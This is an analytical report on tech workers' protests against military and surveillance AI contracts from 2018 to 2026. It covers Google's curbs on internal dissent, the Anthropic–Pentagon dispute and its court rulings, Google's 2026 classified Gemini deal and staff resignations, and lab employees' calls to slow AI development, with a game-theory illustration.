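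A supplier's withdrawal can also make restraint harder, because the obvious remedy for an unreliable supplier is a contract that gives it no grounds for leaving. Google's April 2026 agreement allows "all lawful use" and was more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google may have accepted looser terms partly because it had a greater need to show it was reliable, though nobody involved has said so publicly.

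Managers can learn from a protest how to avoid the next one. In 2018 Google's open meetings about Maven deepened the staff's distrust. In 2026 a Google researcher told Fortune that many colleagues still didn't know about the new Pentagon contract, because the company had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. An internal memo discussed responsible AI and military partnerships without explicitly acknowledging the deal. The normal secrecy around classified work may explain some of this silence, but not why Google kept quiet about the contract's existence, which newspapers had already reported.

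## How companies made protest harder after 2018

The Maven organisers found each other on Google's internal social network and questioned executives at weekly all-hands meetings. There is no sign that Google dismissed any of them for doing so at the time. Within eighteen months of giving up the contract, Google had cut back the meetings, tightened its rules on political talk and dismissed several employees who had been active in other protests.

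### Fewer places to talk

On 23 August 2019 Google issued community guidelines telling employees to do the work it had hired them for and not to spend the day debating politics or the news. It also promised moderators and a tool for reporting offending posts. Such rules would be unremarkable at most companies, but Google's staff had argued about almost anything on internal lists for years. In November Sundar Pichai partly blamed leaks when he made the all-hands meetings monthly and limited them to products and business strategy.

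Google also closed some internal channels, including the social network where the Maven campaign had started. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company had learnt from the episode to "crack down on internal communication", and had closed many mailing lists as well as the network. She had left in 2018, so she probably heard about much of this from former colleagues. Google may also have had a more ordinary reason for closing the network, because it shut Google+, the public version, in April 2019.

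In May 2025, Microsoft began blocking internal emails that contained words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". The company said it wanted to reduce mass political emails to people who had not asked for them.

### Dismissals

On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four employees for what it described as repeated breaches of its data security rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, had helped organise a petition against working with the US border agency. Google said the four had searched for and shared documents unrelated to their jobs. They replied that any employee could open the documents, and that the company was punishing them for organising. In December Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up reminding colleagues of their right to organise. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, issued a complaint accusing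 Google of illegally dismissing Spiers and one of the others.

American law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. It is much less clear that the law protects them when they object to what their company sells, so employees who protest against a military contract may have little legal protection.

The largest round of dismissals came after 16 April 2024, when employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50, according to No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins. The group said some of those dismissed had only been watching, while Google said it had confirmed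 that all of them took part. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

Occupying an executive's office is far more disruptive than signing a letter, and few employers would tolerate it, so the dismissals don't show that signing a petition had become dangerous. But opponents of Nimbus had already tried letters, beginning in 2021, and Google had kept the contract. Employees who wanted to put more pressure on the company now knew they could lose their jobs for it.

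### A contract the supplier can't leave

Google was able to let its Maven contract run out, but its Nimbus contract prevents it from withdrawing its services. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and found that organisations often respond by limiting people's opportunities to challenge them. It gives the Nimbus contract as an example.

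When Israeli officials presented the Nimbus deal in 2021, a finance ministry lawyer said its terms would not let Google and Amazon shut off services in response to a boycott. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract also bars them from restricting how Israeli agencies use the products, even when a use breaks the companies' terms of service. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

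A term like this means that opponents of Nimbus are asking executives to break an agreement and face whatever penalties follow, whereas letting Maven lapse cost Google only future income. The best time to object to such a contract is before the company signs it, but most employees have not heard of it by then.

### Layoffs and willingness to speak

In January 2023 Google announced 12,000 job cuts, about 6% of its workforce. It has since also offered staff voluntary exit packages. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five countries where Google had made these offers since June 2026.

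Layoffs discourage protest even if no manager intends them to. An employee who expects another round of cuts has a reason to avoid attention, and one who loses a job during an industry-wide slump will take longer to find another. The danger is greatest for foreign staff in the United States on H-1B visas, which tie them to their employer. If they lose their job, they generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) identifies this dependence and increasingly common retaliation as obstacles to organising. The study is based on interviews with 44 American tech workers and union staff who had organised anyway, so it can't show how many others decided to keep quiet.

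A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that AI-driven job cuts had also made it harder to mount the kind of opposition that ended Google's role in Maven.

Google employees still sign petitions. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai one asking for job security, with 4,500 signatures, and more than 100 employees rallied outside the company's headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The Maven letter had about as many signatures, while the letter against the 2026 Pentagon contract had roughly a thousand. Layoffs may have shifted employees' attention from what Google sells to whether they will still work there, although a petition about one's own job would probably attract more signatures in any year.

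### Two wins and two defeats

Google's next big dispute after Maven was over Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was developing for China. The Intercept exposed the project in August 2018, and about 1,400 employees soon signed a letter demanding more openness about it. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned. Human rights groups campaigned against Dragonfly, the US vice-president publicly told Google to stop, and the company's own privacy staff objected that the project's managers had shut them out. Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

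Microsoft's employees had less success opposing an augmented-reality headset for the US Army. In February 2019 dozens of them signed a letter asking the company to cancel a contract worth up to $480 million, saying they had not taken their jobs to develop weapons, but Microsoft refused. Two years later the Army agreed to buy production headsets for as much as $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the device complained of headaches and nausea. Anduril took over the programme in 2025, for reasons unrelated to the staff letter.

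Microsoft did give way in another case. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in huge numbers on Microsoft's servers. Current and former employees camped at the company's headquarters, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of the employees involved. On 25 September Smith announced that it had disabled some of the unit's services because its terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

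| Campaign | Outside pressure | What giving way would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Press, rights groups, American politicians | An unreleased product | Google ended it |
| Army headset, 2019 | Little | A large contract and a valued customer | Microsoft kept it |
| Nimbus, since 2021 | Press, activists | Breaking a binding contract | Google kept it |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Press, activists | Some services to one unit | Microsoft cut them off |

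Both successful campaigns, like the one against Maven, had damaging press reports about a particular product or customer and asked for something the company could give up without serious loss. Public attention alone was not enough, since the Nimbus campaign has also had plenty of it.

Pi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. They identify five influences on how a dispute ends: whether people can trace a clear harm to someone, how broad and visible the coalition is, how hard it would be to give way and whether there is an alternative, whether anyone can enforce a change, and how the protesters frame the problem. In their account, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so a strong coalition won't win if the company has no practical way to concede. Four of the disputes, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020,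 ended within a year. In all four, the harm was immediate, its source was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt.

Pi and colleagues' explanation of Nimbus is only partly convincing. They count it among the disputes where the harm was anticipated rather than immediate, but its opponents were protesting during a war. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an anonymous DeepMind employee cites a whistleblower's account that the Israeli military used Google's Gemini model to analyse drone footage. The binding contract explains Google's refusal better than any lack of urgency does. Pi and colleagues also drew their five influences from well-publicised disputes whose results they mostly knew, so the list still needs testing on new disputes.

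In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance, and the reporters supplied evidence that a customer was breaking it, a factor their list doesn't quite capture. Executives could therefore present the decision as enforcing company policy, and could discipline the protesters while doing much of what the protesters wanted. The win was still limited, since Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, and The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

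### Should employees decide who the customers are?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the headset letter by saying that the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". This is a serious argument because a technology company's engineers, unlike a government, can't be voted out by people who dislike their position on defence. The engineers are also few and well paid, some are citizens of other countries, and many of their colleagues may disagree with them.

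Customers have a more practical concern. A hospital or ministry that moves its records onto a company's servers needs to know that the service won't stop because the company's employees object to something the customer has done.

The argument from democracy is weaker than it seems. When employees persuade their company to turn down a contract, the government keeps its policy and has to find another supplier, which it usually can, as the Pentagon did with Maven. Companies often turn down government work for commercial reasons. Nadella's argument also doesn't apply to a company building a censored search engine for an unelected government. And in 2025 Microsoft restricted what the military of an elected government could do with its products. Executives evidently accept that a supplier may set such limits but object to employees setting them.

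The concern about reliability is harder to answer, but it is mostly a reason not to withdraw a service that people already depend on, and a much weaker reason to sign a new contract.

### What a union can add

A petition lasts only as long as people's interest in it, whereas a union has members, dues and paid officials, and in some circumstances the law obliges an employer to negotiate with it. But *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions.

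More than 200 Google employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. It is a minority union, which Sum and colleagues define as a voluntary union that can't negotiate a collective agreement. To bargain on behalf of Google's American staff, a union would normally have to win a majority in an election run by the labour board. The Alphabet Workers Union can publicise grievances and help members file complaints, but Google has no duty to reach an agreement with it.

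British law gives unions an easier route to recognition. Unite and the Communication Workers Union were already seeking recognition at Google UK before the DeepMind campaign, for ordinary workplace reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the 2023 layoffs and repeated reorganisations. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records a joint application by the two unions, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following May.

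### The vote at DeepMind

Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that 98% of the CWU members who voted at DeepMind's London lab backed a request for union recognition. The rest of the staff had no vote, so news reports in May 2026 that the London staff had voted to unionise were overstated. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) repeats the percentage but doesn't give the turnout or the number of members, so the result is weak evidence of opinion among the 1,000 or so people the union wants to represent.

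The members' demands were mostly about ethics:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025
- an independent ethics oversight body
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds

The ZNetwork article adds assurances about redundancies caused by automation. It also says that Google ignored a petition by several hundred employees against dropping the pledge, which helps explain why some of them turned to a union.

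On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that the two sides have 20 working days to negotiate, which they can agree to extend. If the talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. A law that took effect in April had lowered some of the hurdles to recognition.

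Steinhorn reported that by 1 December DeepMind was expecting an election covering about 1,200 people. The union needs more yes votes than no votes, whereas the older rules also required yes votes from at least 40% of the workforce concerned. Employees who support the union said management had meanwhile become more cautious after a departing researcher publicised a lifelong ban on criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google will ease the ban for new hires.

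Google has also let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. The agreement came three days after unions gained a legal right of access, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Even if the DeepMind staff vote yes, Google may not have to discuss military contracts with them. Its lawyers argue that bargaining would cover only pay, hours and holiday, and they appear to be right, because recognition ordered by the committee normally covers those subjects. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on only these three. Bargaining over anything else would need Google's agreement.

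The union could press for that agreement by threatening to strike, and the CWU has talked of "research strikes" in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. DeepMind's researchers are well placed to do this, since Steinhorn's sources say the lab is so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. But British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or who does which job. A right to refuse particular projects could plausibly qualify as a condition of employment. A demand that Google stop selling to the Pentagon would restrain the company more, but it would be much harder to fit within the law.

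## Why Google signed a Pentagon contract in 2026 despite staff protest

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees, and later about 1,000, had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse such work. Pichai had also led Google during the dispute over Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, but this time the company kept the contract. By then the government had shown what it might do to an AI company that refused.

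### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, so the supplier can no longer set narrower limits. Companies had 180 days, until 8 July, to accept it.

The law allows some uses of the technology that many AI researchers oppose. Legal experts told Nolan that officials can buy Americans' personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued to the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

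Anthropic had been negotiating over such terms since the autumn of 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

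On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers and would let none of them hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

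Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under a law meant to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

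More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the agreement it had been negotiating was worth.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She also found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the fear of sabotage during an operation had no technical basis. But she left the Pentagon free to buy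 its AI from another company.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. It refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the company disliked (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

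Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less idea of what could get them excluded. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

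### OpenAI signs and then apologises

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It had publicly said it supported Anthropic's two limits, and maintained that its contract protected them. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

Nolan reported that the deal provoked dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and that at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. By May, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He added that less of OpenAI's contract was public than of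 Google's, so unpublished clauses might weaken that guarantee.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Unlike the Maven letter, which addressed only Google, this one addressed two competing companies on behalf of a third, Anthropic.

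The workers had a strategic reason to do so. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their claim that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Suppose Google would prefer to refuse but expects OpenAI to accept. If Google refused, it would lose the business and perhaps invite punishment, while the Pentagon would get a model anyway. So Google accepts. If OpenAI reasons the same way, both sign, even if both would have preferred that neither did. They could avoid this if each knew the other would refuse, and the workers who signed hoped to give them that assurance.

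The reasoning is sound, but employees could only show their own position. The companies' executives made the decisions, and they had promised each other nothing. Elon Musk's xAI was also outside the group, and Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who campaigned against Google's deal, later conceded that xAI would have handed over its AI whatever Google did. OpenAI made its announcement within hours, before most of the eventual signers had added their names.

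The organisers verified that signers were current employees and let them stay anonymous. The count rose quickly:

- On 27 February Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google.
- An undated early count of more than 450 included almost 400 from Google. About half of the signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.
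- On 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).
- After the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, the total was nearly 1,000, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

The 93 from OpenAI are few compared with the 747 employees who threatened to quit the company in 2023, but those 747 had jobs waiting at Microsoft.

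### A court brief for a competitor

Some researchers at the same companies also supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people working on AI at major companies signed an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders give a court their view of a case. They argued that the government's measures would discourage open debate among the people best placed to understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. OpenAI and Google staff also filed a brief in the Washington case, in a personal capacity.

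Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the employees twice, using their brief to support her finding that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out. The government did not dispute that point, so the brief probably made little difference to the result.

It had more effect at the Pentagon, where the Google signatures revived officials' old doubts about the company. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signers from DeepMind, and also Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose signature attracted the most attention. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

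### One irreplaceable person

Turner's campaign had begun in January, after federal immigration officers had killed at least two people. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He suspected that its executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations, so he looked for a tactic they hadn't prepared for.

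He thought Google would not much care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive its work on AI. Ten of them, or perhaps just one, might be enough to change Pichai's mind. He settled on Dean, who had joined Google as its 30th employee and co-led the Gemini project. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

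Turner saw an advantage in relying on one person. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them huge bonuses to stay. Each would then wonder whether the others were still committed, and the group might fall apart.

He did use a petition, but mainly to show Dean that colleagues would support him. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two in late February, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, citing the New York Times, describes a letter to Dean from more than 100 of Google's AI staff, which was apparently the same petition when it had fewer signatures. For comparison, the nearly 200 people who signed DeepMind's 2024 letter were about 5% of the lab, so opposition among AI researchers may have been as widespread as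 opposition to Maven had been across Google.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Its main terms were:

- The military could not use Google's models to select targets without human control or to profile people indiscriminately. It could use them for purposes such as missile defence.
- The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven people to advise on contracts, two of them from the cloud division.
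- The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
- Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose that they had.
- Google could abolish the body only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved breaches.

These terms would have let Pichai sign almost any contract, provided he was willing to let his AI researchers know about it. They were meant to stop Google from quietly dropping its promises, as it had dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected the limits on use, in which case Google would have had to turn down the contract.

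Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff "never got back to me", Turner wrote. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

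Nobody tested the theory. Turner believes Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But that argument assumes the theory is correct. If Pichai would have let Dean go, the contract would look the same whether or not Dean had made a threat. Dean left in August, three months after the contract was signed, to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the contract.

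The theory is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for their best-known researchers. Maven also provides some support for it, since executives worried about losing top AI researchers in 2018, but thousands of other employees were protesting at the same time. The plan was weak because it depended entirely on one man, who may have valued his work at Google more than Turner hoped.

### What Google signed

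In April employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified AI work. Turner's own proposal would have allowed some of it, but he signed the letter because he preferred an imperfect limit to none. The Information reported Google's deal with the Pentagon within days. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on the messaging app Signal.

The full contract is not public. According to Nolan and the legal experts she interviewed, its main terms are:

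- **Use.** The Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose, and Google cannot veto a use.
- **Safety filters.** Google must adjust them at the government's request. Bullock reads this as an obligation to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.
- **Surveillance and weapons.** The technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

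The agreement therefore places no firm limit on the Pentagon beyond the law, which it already had to obey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

Stricter contract wording might have achieved less than the protesters hoped. Anthropic's limits were binding, but the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. Google would probably have been in the same position on a classified network. Still, a binding clause gives a department's lawyers a reason to stop a project and the supplier grounds to withdraw if a breach becomes public.

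A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a weapon such as a drone. He worried more that these contracts would become normal and still apply when much more capable models arrived.

### Google's reply, and the people who left

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and planned to continue. The number of signers grew to about 1,000, but the company made no known concessions.

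Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". When Turner published his account that summer, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist still at DeepMind at the time, had criticised the company in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*. Like Turner, he had concluded that having well-meaning people take part in decisions was not enough.

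In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, also resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on running electricity grids more efficiently. She stopped working the day after the deal became public, taking sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". Besides the Pentagon contract, her reasons for leaving included Google's work for Israel and her broader belief that racing to deploy AI agents would do harm.

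These departures were spread over more than four months. In May 2018 the press reported about a dozen resignations at once, and executives had reason to wonder how many more would follow. A resignation in June and another in October were much less alarming.

### 2018 and 2026 compared

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of Google's staff | 5–6% | About 0.5% |
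| Known exits over the contract | About a dozen | At least three |
| Rival suppliers | Microsoft and Amazon already worked with the military | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms; Anthropic had refused |
| Government threat | None known | Punishment of Anthropic, and a July deadline for all suppliers |
| Contract value | $15 million over 18 months | Not public |
| Outcome | Google did not renew | Google signed and kept the contract |

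The 0.5% is an estimate based on a workforce of roughly 190,000, the number left after Google cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its staff, in 2023. The share among AI researchers was probably much higher. The 2026 column leaves out Google employees who signed only "We Will Not Be Divided", because nobody has published how much the two lists overlap.

The protest was clearly weaker in 2026, partly because of layoffs and the loss of places to organise. But a protest as large as the one over Maven would probably have failed too, because refusing had become so much more expensive. The calculation used earlier for Maven gives a rough idea of the change. Suppose refusing would have cost Google $2 billion in revenue, at the low end of what Anthropic feared. With the same assumed profit margin of 30%, the lost profit would be $600 million. If each departure cost Google $400,000, 1,500 people would have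 to quit before signing became more expensive than refusing, and fewer people than that signed the letter. If each departure cost $5 million, as losing a leading researcher might, 120 would be enough. Google is much larger than Anthropic and sells far more to the government, so refusing could have cost it a quite different amount.

The government's threat only partly explains why Google signed. In late February, before Anthropic's deadline had passed, the press was already reporting that Google was close to a deal for classified work and had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Google's executives were apparently willing to sign before they had seen Anthropic punished. By the time they signed, ten weeks before the July deadline, a judge had already blocked much of the punishment. The threat probably did more to keep Google from changing its mind under pressure from staff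 than to get it to negotiate in the first place.

The effect of the threat is impossible to separate from that of rival suppliers' readiness to work with the Pentagon. Hegseth could cut off Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, he had other companies to choose from. Those companies may have accepted his terms partly because they saw the consequences of refusing. Their agreement also let Google's managers argue, as they could not in 2018, that the company was only accepting what had become standard terms. The threat's effect is harder still to judge because the contract's value is unknown, and a very profitable deal might have survived a staff protest without any threat.

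Neither the threat nor the competition forced Google to sign, since Anthropic faced both and still refused. But Anthropic's chief executive wanted to refuse, whereas Google's employees had to change the minds of executives who wanted the contract, at a time when the company had the most to lose by refusing.

More publicity would probably not have made Google give up the contract, but it might have won the staff some binding terms. OpenAI's executives also wanted a deal, but they promised to renegotiate after customers and journalists joined the staff in attacking it. Google's contract got much less attention, even inside the company. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping that people had moved on after the uproar over OpenAI.

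## Lab employees who signed calls to slow AI, 2023 and 2026

Employees who want AI as a whole to slow down have a harder task than the Maven protesters had, even when their executives agree with them. Google could give up Maven and remain much the same company, but a lab that stops training new models gives up its main business and gives its rivals time to overtake it.

In March 2023, roughly a dozen Google and DeepMind employees signed a public letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful models for six months. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a much milder public statement addressed to the US government.

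### Why a lab can't easily slow down alone

A lab that pauses risks everything it hopes to earn from its next model. Its employees may lose money too, since many own shares in the company. The lab also has more to lose than Google did if a competitor continues the work. Palantir's work on Maven did little harm to Google, but if OpenAI stopped training and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic would soon have the better model and many of OpenAI's customers.

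Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) borrows a term from game theory for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both held back. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are only an illustration:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
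|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A races either way. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

Now suppose a government can detect racing and impose a penalty worth 1.5 points. Racing against a lab that slows then brings 2.5 points, less than the 3 from slowing, and racing against a lab that races brings 0.5, less than the 1 from slowing, so both labs slow down. The penalty only has to exceed the advantage of racing, but it must apply to every lab, and somebody must be able to check which labs are racing.

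The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military AI, hoped that reassuring each company about the other would be enough. In the table, reassurance makes no difference, because A races even when it is certain that B has slowed.

In principle, employees could themselves impose the penalty for breaking an agreed limit. If enough researchers at every lab were ready to resign the day their employer broke the limit, the employer would lose more than it gained. But this would require researchers at every serious competitor, including those in China, to take part. If the staff of only one lab make the threat, they weaken only that lab, and if they then leave for a rival, they speed the rival up.

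The table may be too pessimistic, because it values racing ahead of a rival more highly than slowing down together. Executives who thought an uncontrolled AI system would harm them as much as anyone else might prefer to slow down together, and reassurance could then work. Whether it would work therefore depends largely on how dangerous executives really believe the technology to be.

### The pause letter

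The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

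So the letter addressed the race by saying that everyone had to stop together. But it could not make anyone stop, and its fallback was a government moratorium that no government was preparing.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter therefore came from outside the labs and a few lab employees signed it, whereas Google's own employees wrote the Maven letter.

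**Who signed from the labs.** The institute's selection of prominent signers includes three DeepMind researchers: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. (Krakovna had co-founded the institute, so her signature was hardly a surprise.) An early report by The Decoder also counted three people from DeepMind, plus one Google employee. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy with more than 1,300 entries, has a few more names from the big companies:

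| Employer given in the list | Names |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | 3 |
| Google | 4 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Microsoft | About 8 |
| OpenAI | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 |

Most of the Google and Microsoft signers were software engineers, and their entries don't suggest that they trained large models. Readers who later searched the official list counted seven researchers and engineers from DeepMind and still nobody from Anthropic. They also found one entry for a research scientist at OpenAI, but no sign that anyone by that name worked there. Probably nobody working at OpenAI signed, although Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* mentions former OpenAI employees among the signers.

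Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but thousands of other names remained less certain. The unofficial copy lists several people twice and gives one man the same biography as a retired American senator.

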